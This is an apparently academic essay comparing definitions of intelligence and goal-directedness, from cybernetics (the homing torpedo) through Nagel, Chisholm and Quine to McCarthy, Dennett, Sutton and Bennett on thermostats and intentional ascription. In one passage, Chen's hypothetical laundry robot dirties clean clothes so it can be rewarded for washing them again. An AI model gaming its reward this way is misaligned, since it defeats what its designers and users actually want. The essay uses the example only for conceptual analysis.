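Coelho Mollo thinks a scientific term should serve a purpose that no other term already serves, so the account also has to distinguish intelligence from related ideas. In this account, cognition consists of processes inside a system. Many researchers think these processes are computations over internal representations, and others think they are the processes by which a living thing maintains and organises itself. On either view, cognition includes automatic habits and perceptual biases, which are neither flexible nor general. Intelligence is more demanding because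 it requires the four kinds of behaviour.

Rationality is usually narrower than intelligence. Philosophers and psychologists tend to mean reasoning that leads to beliefs, while economists and evolutionary biologists tend to mean behaviour that is close to optimal by some standard. Coelho Mollo allows that Deep Blue may be rational at chess and AlphaGo at Go, but holds that neither is intelligent, because neither can do anything else. They may not be cognitive either. Conversely, if cognition requires a system to maintain itself, a computer could be intelligent without being cognitive.

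Intentionality comes back when Coelho Mollo asks how systems produce intelligent behaviour. An internal representation is a state that carries information about something outside the system, or stands in for it, and that the system uses for this reason to guide its behaviour. Because the state is about something, it has intentionality. Many cognitive scientists explain intelligence by representations, but Coelho Mollo objects that inflexible kinds of cognition may involve them too. To help explain very general and flexible behaviour, Coelho Mollo points to a system of representations that can store pieces of information, reuse them and combine them in new ways, roughly as a language combines words. Map-like representations may be enough for finding one's way around or dealing with a social group, and simpler structures for less flexible behaviour. Internal representations are still only part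 of the explanation, because people also rely on written language, maps and landmarks.

This is one reply to the redundancy objection. Representations may add nothing to a description of what a system does, but they can help explain how it does it, and a good explanation may help predict what it will do in a new situation. The reply is weaker for goals. Coelho Mollo says that a system may represent its goals, or its processes may simply guide behaviour towards them without representing them. In the second case, an observer can't learn the system's goals from its representations.

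### Predicting the future and benefiting from it

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Chen calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, intends it to allow fair comparisons between people and AI systems, and argues for it by criticising other definitions.

One definition Chen criticises equates intelligence with maximising reward. In the marshmallow experiment, children could have more marshmallows if they waited, and people usually regard waiting as the intelligent choice. Chen argues that a tester who counts reward at every step will favour the child who grabs a marshmallow at once, while one who counts only the final total can't tell whether a child who waited foresaw the larger reward. A child who dislikes marshmallows may also do badly for reasons unrelated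 to intelligence.

Rewards inside the system raise other problems. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, organisms act to minimise surprise. If so, it is hard to see why an animal would ever leave a dark, empty room. Chen imagines a laundry robot that gets an internal reward for cleaning clothes, so it dirties clean clothes in order to wash them again. Testers also cannot measure a person's internal rewards and compare them with a program's.

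Some of these objections don't work against Υ. It adds up reward over the whole run, so it doesn't favour grabbing reward early, and it covers so many environments that luck should matter less. The laundry robot may be quite intelligent, since it has found a good way to get its reward, even though its designers wanted something else. But the child who dislikes marshmallows and the dog that has just eaten are equally a problem for Υ.

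Chen objects mainly that defining intelligence as adaptation is too broad. The definition would cover viruses that infect several species, tardigrades (microscopic animals) that survive freezing and high pressure, and birds that migrate successfully but partly by instinct. Chen also thinks the definition undervalues planning, because it is based on how well a system copes with its present environment. The objection about breadth is stronger against a definition that counts survival as success than against Coelho Mollo's, which also requires behaviour that changes appropriately with experience.

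Chen considers counting an adaptation only if it rests on the individual's own beliefs and desires, which would bring intentionality into the definition explicitly. Chen rejects this remedy because it would make the definition less exact and harder to test. Yet the Extended Predictive Hypothesis seems to require something very similar. A prediction is about the future, much as a belief is about something, and Chen says an intelligent subject must be motivated to gain benefits.

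Chen argues that intelligence requires more than prediction, since weather forecasting systems predict well but few people call them intelligent. It also requires "gainability", the ability to think of possible actions and judge how valuable their results would be. For example, two people may both foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella. Chen also distinguishes spontaneous prediction, such as planning a route across a city, from reactive prediction, such as seeing that a truck is about to hit you. Plants and fungi are unlikely to have the spontaneous kind.

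The meaning of "benefit" is less clear, because Chen's examples use different standards. Chen counts harming oneself for the sake of family or religion as intelligent if it serves what the person values, so the person acting sets the standard. Chen says that whether it is intelligent for an animal to lick a wound depends on whether the observer believes that licking helps wounds heal. Chen also proposes testing a laundry robot by how wet the clothes are at the end, a standard chosen by the tester.

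These standards can conflict. Chen holds that today's AI agents lack gainability, even those that run without waiting for input. But a laundry robot that took the clothes in before the rain would do well on the proposed test. If it lacked gainability, dry clothes would not benefit the robot, and the test would have measured how well it served its owners.

The Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore doesn't answer the presupposition objection. If the subject's values define benefit, a tester must find out what the subject values, and if the tester defines it instead, the situation is the same as with Goertzel's weights. A biological account could define benefit by what keeps an organism alive, but Chen's examples of self-sacrifice don't fit that standard well.

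The requirement that the benefit come from a prediction is easier to put in behavioural terms. Somebody who carries an umbrella every day will stay dry in the rain without having predicted it. A tester can tell this person from a good forecaster by watching whether they carry an umbrella on clear days. Similarly, a tester could change the rules of the marshmallow experiment to see whether a child still waits when waiting no longer brings a benefit.

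### Wealth, strength and charm

If intelligence is the ability to get one's way, then money, muscles and good looks would seem to count as intelligence, because they also help people get their way. In one of Chen's examples, two people correctly predict a good olive harvest. One cuts down on olive oil until the price falls, while the other reserves oil presses and makes a fortune by renting them out. Chen concludes that the investor is more intelligent because she benefited more from the same prediction. But reserving presses takes money, which the other person may not have had.

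Chen raises a similar objection to definitions based on solving complex problems. A person inside a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision can solve more problems than the same person outside it, but is no more intelligent. The objection also applies to the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, because gainability depends partly on the actions a subject sees as achievable, and a stronger body makes more actions achievable. Chen's suggested tests would sensibly equalise physical abilities in a simulated world, but the definition gives no reason for doing so.

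Legg and Hutter's framework provides an explanation, because it scores only the policy. Money in the bank and strong arms are part of the environment's state. To compare two policies fairly, a tester has to start both of them from the same state. Suppose a shrewd and a careless policy can each start out rich or poor, and earn these rewards:

| Policy | Starts rich | Starts poor | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
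| Shrewd | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Careless | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A careless person who starts out rich does better than a shrewd person who starts out poor, but the shrewd policy does better from either starting point. Υ includes both kinds of start, so being born rich doesn't raise a policy's score, but becoming rich does if the policy brings it about and the environment rewards it. An observer who only watches each person in their own surroundings can't separate the effect of the policy from that of the starting point, which makes Goertzel's measure harder to estimate from real life.

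Charm is partly an asset and partly a skill. A pleasant face counts as part of the environment, while knowing when to smile and what to say is part of the policy. Speed of thought is harder to classify. If the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks, a faster brain produces a different policy, and any benefit is attributed to that policy. But a fast brain could also be treated as good equipment, like a strong arm. The framework gives a clear answer only after someone has decided what counts as the agent and what counts as its equipment.

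Some researchers doubt that anybody can draw this boundary without distorting the facts. Coelho Mollo notes that what counts as general, flexible and adaptive behaviour depends on what a system's body allows it to do. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of definitions, goes further and rejects the picture of AI as a software mind separate from its body. It adopts the view that a system's purpose is what it does and that a body implies a set of goals.

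On that view, neither a tester nor an observer has to supply the goal. To answer the presupposition objection this way, one would need a rule for inferring a body's goals from facts about it, including the goals it fails to achieve. For example, a bird with a broken wing flaps and stays on the ground, but staying on the ground is surely not its purpose. Its body may imply other goals, such as feeding, which the flapping fails to serve.

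## The homing torpedo and whether purpose can be read off behaviour

The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed a way to tell from the outside whether something has a goal in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), long before Legg and Hutter. They wanted a description of purpose that fits machines and living things equally well. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there.

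### From behaviour to purpose

Rosenblueth and colleagues consider only an object's inputs and outputs, and deliberately ignore what the object is made of and how its parts work together. An output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that modifies the object. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, stresses that ignoring internal structure makes it possible to compare machines with organisms, because they behave in similar ways but differ greatly inside.

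The paper then sorts behaviour into narrower and narrower classes. Its examples include a clock and a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. Such a torpedo might steer by the sound of a ship's propellers.

Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output. A thrown stone gets its energy from the thrower, so its flight is passive. The torpedo has a motor and the clock has a wound spring, so both are active.

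Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal, they mean a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For the torpedo, this is contact with the ship. A clock is not purposeful by this definition. Its maker had a purpose, and its movement is orderly, but they see no final condition towards which the movement is directed. A gun is not purposeful either, since people can fire it at random. They also point out that some machines, such as roulette wheels, are designed to be purposeless.

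Negative feedback guides some purposeful behaviour along the way, with the remaining error controlling each correction. Suppose the ship is 20 degrees to the right of the torpedo's heading. If the torpedo turns by half the error each second, the error shrinks to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. If it overcorrects, turning by two and a half times the error, it swings 50 degrees to the right, which leaves the ship 30 degrees to its left. The next turn leaves the ship 45 degrees to its right, and the swings grow until the torpedo misses.

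Wiener and Bigelow knew of this fault in machines. According to Nahas, Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients had a similar problem when picking something up, and Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum. A patient with this tremor who lifts a glass of water makes larger and larger swings as it nears the mouth, and spills it. Based on this similarity between the behaviour of machines and patients, the paper suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

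A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not guided by feedback, because it ends before the snake's eyes could redirect it. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Teleology, or explanation by ends, was distrusted because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. The torpedo turns because of its current error, whether or not it ever hits anything, so explaining its behaviour by its goal avoids this problem.

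Feedback-guided behaviour can be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, since the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. An observer could classify the torpedo by its track. If it always turns towards where the sound is currently coming from, it follows a curve and ends up chasing the ship from behind. If it predicts, it heads straight for a point in front of the ship.

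### Who does the interpreting

The classification doesn't mention beliefs or desires, but the word "interpreted" implies an interpreter. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition of purposeful behaviour is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". They keep the concept because they find it useful and think that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Somebody who lifts a glass to drink chooses the purpose, not the muscle contractions. An experimenter can make the arm move by stimulating the motor area of the brain, but this doesn't produce a purpose.

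"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defends the concept of purpose by appealing to the awareness of voluntary activity. Awareness is neither an input nor an output, so this appeal seems to fall outside the paper's own method. One could reply that behaviour would still reveal whether a movement was voluntary. If someone moved the glass, a drinker's hand would follow it, but a hand set in motion by an experimenter would not. This is a good reply, but it replaces awareness with a test that the 1943 definition doesn't include.

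A torpedo presumably has no awareness, so an observer must interpret its behaviour, and that observer probably knows what torpedoes are for. Nahas reports that the philosopher Hans Jonas complained that such accounts confuse serving a purpose with carrying one out. But Rosenblueth and colleagues call the torpedo *intrinsically* purposeful, and there is a case for separating its goal from its maker's. Suppose it turns round and homes in on the submarine that fired it. The navy wanted to sink an enemy ship, yet the torpedo corrects every deviation from a course towards its own side. Tugby (2024) reports in *Teleology* that Rosenblueth and Wiener themselves later argued that a machine's goal could differ from what its designer intended.

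### The exchange of 1950

In October 1950 the journal *Philosophy of Science* carried a critique by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) objects to Rosenblueth and colleagues' definitions one by one. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor notes that, by this definition, a still object behaves whenever things move around it, so a lamp post behaves when a bus goes past. They also never define "correlation", and in the ordinary sense of the word any two mutually related things are correlated.

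On this reading, the definition of purpose covers almost anything that moves under its own power and eventually stops, including some clocks. A clock driven by a falling weight runs until the weight touches the bottom of the case, a final condition in which the weight has a definite relation in space to another object. Rosenblueth and colleagues would surely answer that the clock doesn't strive for this, but that answer would be circular, because striving is what they set out to define.

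In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complain that Taylor objects to practically everything in their 1943 paper. According to Nahas, they respond by widening their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a compass needle or a roulette wheel with a small weight on its rim. In 1943 they had used a roulette wheel as their example of purposelessness. They also insist that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", without any study of the acting object or speculation about its structure.

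This position is consistent, but it concedes most of what Taylor wanted to show. If a compass needle is purposeful, the word "purposeful" no longer separates agents from mechanisms. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept that, since they were looking for a single way to study both. Anyone who wants to identify agents by their behaviour needs a stricter definition.

Taylor's rejoinder offers a stricter account, in which purposeful behaviour comes from an agent's desire for something and the belief, perhaps unconscious, that the behaviour will bring it about. This excludes both the compass needle and the torpedo. But the account explicitly relies on desire and belief, which, according to the presupposition objection, behavioural definitions already assume without saying so.

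### Persistence, plasticity and the pendulum

Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to narrow the definition without appealing to desires. In the version Tugby sets out, goal-directed behaviour is plastic and persistent. It is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if the system changes what it does to make up for disturbances.

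The torpedo has both marks. The crew can fire it from either side of the ship, and if the ship turns, the torpedo turns after it. The clock doesn't correct for interference. If somebody holds the minute hand still for ten minutes, the clock stays ten minutes slow. The clock whose weight reaches the bottom of the case doesn't correct for it either, since a delay doesn't change how it runs. An observer can carry out all these tests without opening the devices, and the tests replace the loose phrase "may be interpreted" with a prediction about what will happen if conditions change.

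Nagel gave the idea a more exact form. One part of a system in a goal state G may change in a way that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is "directively organised" towards G if the other parts then change so that it stays in G or returns to it. For a steam engine, G might be running within a certain range of speeds. When the engine runs too fast, the arms of its governor spread out and reduce the supply of steam, which slows the engine. Systems can have more or less of this organisation, depending on how many kinds of disturbance they can compensate for.

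But a pendulum seems to qualify too, and hardly anybody thinks that a pendulum is trying to hang straight down. If a gust of wind pushes it aside, it swings in smaller and smaller arcs until it comes to rest at its lowest point, whichever side it starts from and however strong the gust was.

Nagel excludes the pendulum by requiring the states of a system's parts to be independent of one another. An engine and its governor meet this requirement because one controls the other only through a particular connection. If an engineer unhooks them, any speed of the engine is compatible with any speed of the governor's arms. Likewise, if somebody cuts the wire between the torpedo's microphones and its rudder, the rudder can point in any direction, wherever the sound comes from. When a pendulum's bob of mass *m* hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its path with a force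 of *mg* sin θ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The angle fixes the force, and there is no connection to cut that would make them independent.

Nagel's condition means that the definition is no longer behavioural. Imagine two sealed boxes, each with a needle on the lid that swings back to north whenever someone pushes it. One needle is a magnet. The other has a sensor and a motor, which an engineer has tuned to copy the magnet's movements exactly. By Nagel's condition the motorised needle is goal-directed and the magnet is not, but an observer can tell them apart only by opening the boxes. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to find agents by their behaviour alone, though not for Nagel, who wanted to describe goals in mechanical terms and had no reason to avoid looking at mechanisms.

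Tugby describes another way to exclude the pendulum, which is to require negative feedback, and thinks a pendulum clearly has none. That depends on how feedback is defined. Rosenblueth and colleagues explain it in terms of error relative to a goal, so using it to define goals would be circular. Taylor restates it without the word "goal", saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose what it is doing. A pendulum arguably fits this description, since the further the bob swings out, the harder gravity pulls it back. To exclude it, one would have to require something like a sensor, which is again a fact about the object's internal structure.

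A committed behaviourist could accept that the pendulum is goal-directed. Tugby asks why we shouldn't say that a ball which rolls back to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed, only much less so than a homing missile. The ball rolls back when pushed within the bowl, but if someone puts it on the floor it stays there. The missile can adjust to a far wider range of changes. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree keeps the definition behavioural and explains why missiles are the more convincing example, but it gives up any sharp line between agents and mechanisms.

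### Goals that don't exist and goals that compete

Taylor objected in 1950 that the goal-object may be missing, and Israel Scheffler developed the objection in 1959. Persistence and plasticity don't answer it. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, one of Wiener's teachers at Harvard, had already described a person hunting for a pin where there is no pin. Tugby adds the example of scientists searching for an element they have no hope of discovering. No route leads to something that doesn't exist, so there can't be several routes to it. The 1943 account has the same problem because it requires signals from the goal at some point in purposeful behaviour, and a missing pin doesn't send any.

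Scheffler's other difficulty is that several goals can fit the same act. Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it. The baby may want milk, a cuddle, or somebody to play with. If he got one of these and stopped crying, that would be some evidence of what he wanted, but he gets none of them.

Both difficulties arise if the torpedo's target drops a decoy that makes the noise of propellers. The torpedo turns away from the ship and hits the decoy. It failed if its goal was to hit the ship, but succeeded if its goal was to hit the source of the loudest propeller noise, and its track is the same either way. An ordinary successful run doesn't show which goal it had either, because the ship and the noise are in the same place.

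The obvious remedy is to ask what the system *would* have done in other circumstances. Scheffler imagines a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. The door never opens, but the dog would go out if it did, so its goal is to get out. A behavioural definition can use facts like this because a policy specifies what the system does in every possible history, not only the one that happened. Similarly, an engineer could play the decoy's noise with no ship nearby, or silence the ship's engines, and see which way the torpedo goes.

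Tugby uses an objection by the philosopher Lowell Nissen to show where this goes wrong. Suppose it is freezing outside, and when the door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and stays where it is. It had been trying to get out, but it changed its mind. One could add the condition that the dog would leave if the door opened *and its goal stayed the same*, but that uses the word "goal" to explain what a goal is. Saying that the dog would leave in ideal conditions is also circular, though less obviously, because ideal conditions are those in which nothing makes the dog give up its goal.

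More testing doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose an observer knows how the dog would respond in every kind of weather. It leaves when the air is mild and stays when it is freezing. Perhaps it wanted to get out and the cold changed its mind, or perhaps it only ever wanted to get out if it was warm. Everything the dog would do is consistent with both explanations. Tugby also asks whether the goal explains the behaviour or the behaviour explains the goal. If the dog would go through the door *because* it wants to get out, its behaviour is evidence of the goal but isn't what the goal consists in.

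Some philosophers use a system's inner workings to determine its purpose. Frederick Adams, for instance, holds that a feedback system contains a representation of its goal, which fixes what the goal is even when the system fails to reach it. If a torpedo stored a recording of one ship's engines, its goal would be to hit that ship, or at least something that sounds like it. This ambiguity shows that the representation needs interpreting, as behaviour does. Appealing to a representation also brings intentionality and inner workings back into the account of purpose.

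### Chisholm and Quine

If Chisholm was right that intentional sentences can't be translated into other terms, every such repair will fail. He thought that only psychology needs such sentences. In one of his examples, a man expects to meet his aunt at a railway station. A behaviourist might say that the man is in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if he met her and disrupted if she failed to appear. But he might meet his aunt and take her for somebody else, or meet a stranger and take her for his aunt. To cover these cases, the behaviourist has to say who the man thinks the woman is, which requires another intentional sentence.

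The example of the dog in the cave led to the same kind of circle. In each case, what the creature does depends on both its goal and how it takes its situation to be, so a translation that removes one intentional term has to bring in another. This explains why the failures look alike and why adding more conditions hasn't helped, though it doesn't prove that no translation could succeed.

W. V. Quine agreed with Chisholm that the translation can't be done. Chisholm concluded that a purely behavioural description leaves out something real, which gives the presupposition objection its strongest support. Quine held instead that a strict account of reality should mention only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms, and should exclude talk of beliefs and desires if it can't be reduced to these.

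Quine's reason for siding with behaviour appears in *Word and Object* (1960), where he argued that two people could translate an unknown language in conflicting ways that both fitted everything its speakers would ever be disposed to say. He concluded that no further fact makes one translation right, and he thought the same was true of the content of beliefs. By the same reasoning, if two goals fit everything a dog would do in every situation, it is a mistake to ask which goal the dog really has. Tugby's intuition, by contrast, is that there should be a definite fact about what the crying baby wanted. Most parents would agree, and a theory that denies it needs a strong argument. Quine assumes that behaviour and physical make-up are all the evidence there could be, which Chisholm's side would dispute.

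Quine considered talk of beliefs and desires indispensable in practice. A lookout can still warn the helmsman that the torpedo is after the ship. Quine's strict account, however, would include only the torpedo's construction, the sound reaching its microphones and the movements of its rudder.

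## The thermostat and whether a goal is only a useful description

Quine left talk of goals out of his strict account of the world. A thermostat is an easy case for checking what such talk contributes, because we fully understand how it works.

### One device under two descriptions

A thermostat set to 20 degrees might follow a rule of switching the heating on when its sensor reads 19 and off when it reads 21. People also say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, and that it turns the heating on because it thinks the room is too cold.

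Saying that this thermostat wants something seems to add little, and it can mislead. It doesn't help us predict what happens at 19.5 degrees, where the heating may be on or off. A person who wanted a warm room would shut an open window, but a thermostat only works its switch. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating goes off and the rest of the room gets cold. Anyone who knows the rule can predict this, but someone relying on the goal has to add that the thermostat now has a false belief.

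McCarthy (1979) argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that a thermostat has beliefs. It can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its one goal is that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather or about its own beliefs. McCarthy doesn't claim that it understands the concept "too cold", since the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the device.

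McCarthy calls an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. Such an ascription is legitimate but hardly useful for a simple thermostat, and he admits that he defends it partly to provoke. McCarthy (1983) compares leaving out such easy cases to starting the number system at two because nobody needs a number to count nothing or one thing.

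The ascribed beliefs should be reasonably consistent and change sensibly with the machine's inputs, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two ascriptions explain the behaviour equally well, McCarthy prefers the one with fewer beliefs, so he ascribes none to a stone. Complexity is not his main criterion. He remarks in a note that a car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to find any beliefs or goals to ascribe to the car.

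Ascribing beliefs becomes more useful as the system gets bigger. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water and couldn't, because a valve was stuck. A plumber would check a different part of the house for each explanation. Similarly, if a program that shares a computer among many users won't run somebody's job, perhaps it believes that he has used up his quota or has just had a turn. An engineer can test these ideas without knowing much about the code.

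McCarthy also considers a program whose complete listing we have, so that we could simulate what it would do in any environment. This is close to the first premise of the redundancy objection, which supposes a full account of a system's responses. He gives several reasons for ascribing beliefs to the program anyway. We may not be able to observe its current state, the simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and perhaps no finite number of simulations would yield a general statement about what the program does. But he concedes that these reasons all concern the limits of what we can find out, and a being without those limits would have no use for the beliefs.

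One of his remarks suggests a reason that doesn't depend on ignorance. Thermostats measure temperature in many ways, such as with a bending metal strip or an electronic sensor, and the same three beliefs fit all of them. However, the switching rule fits all of them too, because it doesn't depend on how they measure temperature either. The goal would cover more than the rule only if different devices kept their rooms at 20 degrees by doing different things, such as burning gas, opening a vent or lowering a blind.

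### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one predicts from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that each part does what it is supposed to do. From the intentional stance, one asks what a rational agent in the thing's position would do. Each stance takes less effort than the one before it but carries a greater risk of error. People playing against a chess computer nearly always take the intentional stance and expect the computer to make the best move it can find.

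*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) quotes an early passage in which Dennett says we should decide pragmatically whether a computer is an intentional system, without asking whether it really has beliefs. Some computers clearly are intentional systems, because the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict them. This makes it sound as though beliefs and goals exist only for the person making the prediction.

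Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that goals are more than useful descriptions. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program made them all by drawing a row of black bars and then adding random noise. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions, at about ten bits each, takes far fewer. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has thought of it.

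He then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A single rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Mathematicians have shown that one could build a working computer out of such cells, and a computer can play chess. An observer who didn't know the grid was running a chess program could still predict it perfectly, by calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who knew could look for White's best move instead. The second method is much faster but riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. The talk of chess moves picks out a regularity that exists in the cells. It doesn't fill a gap in what the observers know about the mechanism, because both can see every cell and know the physics completely.

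Dennett thinks the same is true of people. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that they will duck, but it would be hopeless to calculate this from the light entering their eyes and the chemistry of their nerves. He contrasts this with astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere but have never predicted events well enough to get rich by betting on them.

The thermostat passes this test easily. Suppose an engineer logs the temperature and the position of the switch every minute for a day. Someone who knows only that the thermostat "wants" 20 degrees can describe the temperatures briefly, as staying within a degree or so of 20, so the goal is a real pattern in the log. But they can't work out the position of the switch from the goal, because the heating may be on or off between 19 and 21 degrees. The switching rule and the starting position give every entry for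 the switch. The rule also explains the temperatures, provided that the room warms when the heating is on and cools when it is off. Dennett's test compares a description with the full list of data, not with the best rival description, so it doesn't show that we learn anything from the goal that we couldn't get from the rule.

It may also be unclear which goals and beliefs the pattern involves. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have a scheme for interpreting a woman named Ella. Both schemes predict her well over the years, and both men treat their mistakes as noise. But Brown's scheme implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. Dennett argues that even if she does, this need not show that Brown's interpretation was better, since Jones's may have done better elsewhere. There could be two equally real patterns and no deeper fact about which beliefs she had.

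McCarthy does not expect rival ascriptions of belief to fit equally well in any case of practical interest. He compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cipher, where two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. If rival ascriptions were common, he says, we would notice ambiguities about our acquaintances that we could never resolve. But the thermostat resembles a very short message, because its few responses fit the goal of keeping its own sensor at 20 degrees just as well as the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees.

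### Sutton's definition

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward), accepts McCarthy's definition of intelligence in terms of achieving goals. But the definition doesn't explain what a goal is, so Sutton uses the intentional stance to explain it. *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on a page that Sutton published in 2016, describes a goal-seeking system as one "more usefully understood in terms of its outcomes than in terms of its mechanisms".

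A householder can most usefully think of the thermostat as trying to keep a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it needs to think about its switch and wiring. On Sutton's definition, the thermostat is therefore a goal-seeking system for the householder but not for the technician. Neither is wrong, because having a goal is a relation between the system and an observer.

This answers the presupposition objection, because the definition requires only a comparison between two ways of understanding a system, not a prior notion of what the system wants. But if goals depend on the observer, so does intelligence, since Sutton defines intelligence by goals. A being that could calculate every nerve impulse as easily as we read a dial might find mechanisms at least as useful as outcomes for predicting people. For that being, nobody would have goals, and by McCarthy's definition nobody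 would be intelligent. Dennett can reply that the pattern in people's behaviour would still exist even if the being didn't need it. Sutton's definition, as Matuschak reports it, rules out that reply because it defines goals by what is useful.

In an interview published by AIhub, Sutton also says that a modern way to formulate a goal is in terms of reward, as Legg and Hutter do. This account and his other one can differ on whether a system has a goal. A program that receives a reward but hasn't yet learned from it has a goal in its designers' sense, although an observer might predict it best by reading the code. An ordinary thermostat receives no reward, but the householder can still treat it as having a goal.

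### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, wants a firmer justification than usefulness. He starts from the principle that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. A thermostat at least imitates this structure, unlike a drinks machine described by Ned Block. The machine charges a dime for a Coke, so after receiving one nickel it gives a Coke when it receives a second. Block compared its state after the first nickel to a desire for another. Bennett objects that the machine does nothing it could be said to "think" will bring it another nickel.

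Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks why we should ever explain behaviour by thoughts and wants if chemistry can explain it more deeply and precisely. He considers four answers. The first is that chemistry can't explain some human movements, which he says nobody believes any more. The second is that we often don't know the chemistry, which would make talk of wants a stopgap. The third is that we need no justification and may talk as we please, and Bennett thinks Dennett often sounds as if he held this view. The fourth, Bennett's own, is that explaining behaviour by wants can reveal a unity in it that a chemical explanation would miss.

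He turns this answer into a requirement, the unity condition. A system has genuine beliefs and goals only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets both of these conditions:

- A single intentional account covers the whole class. That is, there is one kind of goal, G, and on each occasion the system did what it did because it thought that this was the way to get G.
- No single mechanistic generalisation covers the class.

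For Bennett, a mechanistic generalisation links one kind of sensory input to one kind of motor output, such as a certain smell to a flick of the tongue. He allows a few quantities to vary, such as the direction of the flick. "Evidence that food is within reach" isn't one kind of sensory input, because a rustle, a scent and a movement in the grass may have nothing in common except what they are evidence of. Likewise, "doing something likely to get food" isn't one kind of motor output.

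| System | What it responds to | What it does | Does one mechanistic generalisation cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | The temperature of its sensor | Opens or closes a switch | Yes |
| Animal with tentacles | A trace of one chemical in the water | Waves its tentacles, then brings them to its mouth | Yes |
| Hunting animal | Many sights, smells and sounds | Runs, climbs, digs, swims or keeps still | No |

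The thermostat does not qualify as having a goal, because its switching rule explains everything that the goal might. Bennett holds that when a single physical account explains as much as an intentional one, the intentional account is false, however stimulating it may be. He goes further than McCarthy, who thought such an account legitimate but not very useful.

The hunting animal passes Bennett's test. It uses different muscles on different occasions, in response to different senses, but each time it does something likely to bring it food. A physiologist could explain each episode separately, and probably better. But Bennett doesn't find it credible that physiology would reveal anything common to these episodes that isn't also shared by behaviour unrelated to food. Seeing them as attempts to get food also allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible, such as "It will go after that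 rabbit somehow."

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies would fail the condition. Bennett accepts that result if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. If it makes the same movement in response to a wide variety of clues, it passes, because the inputs are diverse enough. The reverse case, in which a simple, unvarying stimulus sets off many different movements, each right for the occasion, would be magic, because the creature would have no way of knowing which movement to make.

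Bennett's account also makes some progress with goals that don't exist, which the persistence and plasticity account couldn't handle. Suppose a dog digs where there is no bone. Digging there won't get it a bone, but given the dog's senses, the place may be relevantly similar to others where there is a bone and digging would probably get it. Bennett therefore describes mistaken behaviour by comparing the actual situation with similar ones in which the behaviour would work. Making this comparison requires some study of what the animal can perceive and tell apart, but it doesn't require first knowing what the animal believes.

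The condition also helps to decide between goals. A monkey that gives an alarm call when it sees a leopard may want the others to climb trees, or may want them to believe that a leopard is near. If it calls only when this would send them up trees, the simpler goal covers all the cases. If it also calls when they are already in the trees, and when they could use the information in some other way, the cases have in common that the others will act appropriately to the presence of a leopard. Bennett says that without language this is as near as we can get to wanting them to believe that a leopard is near.

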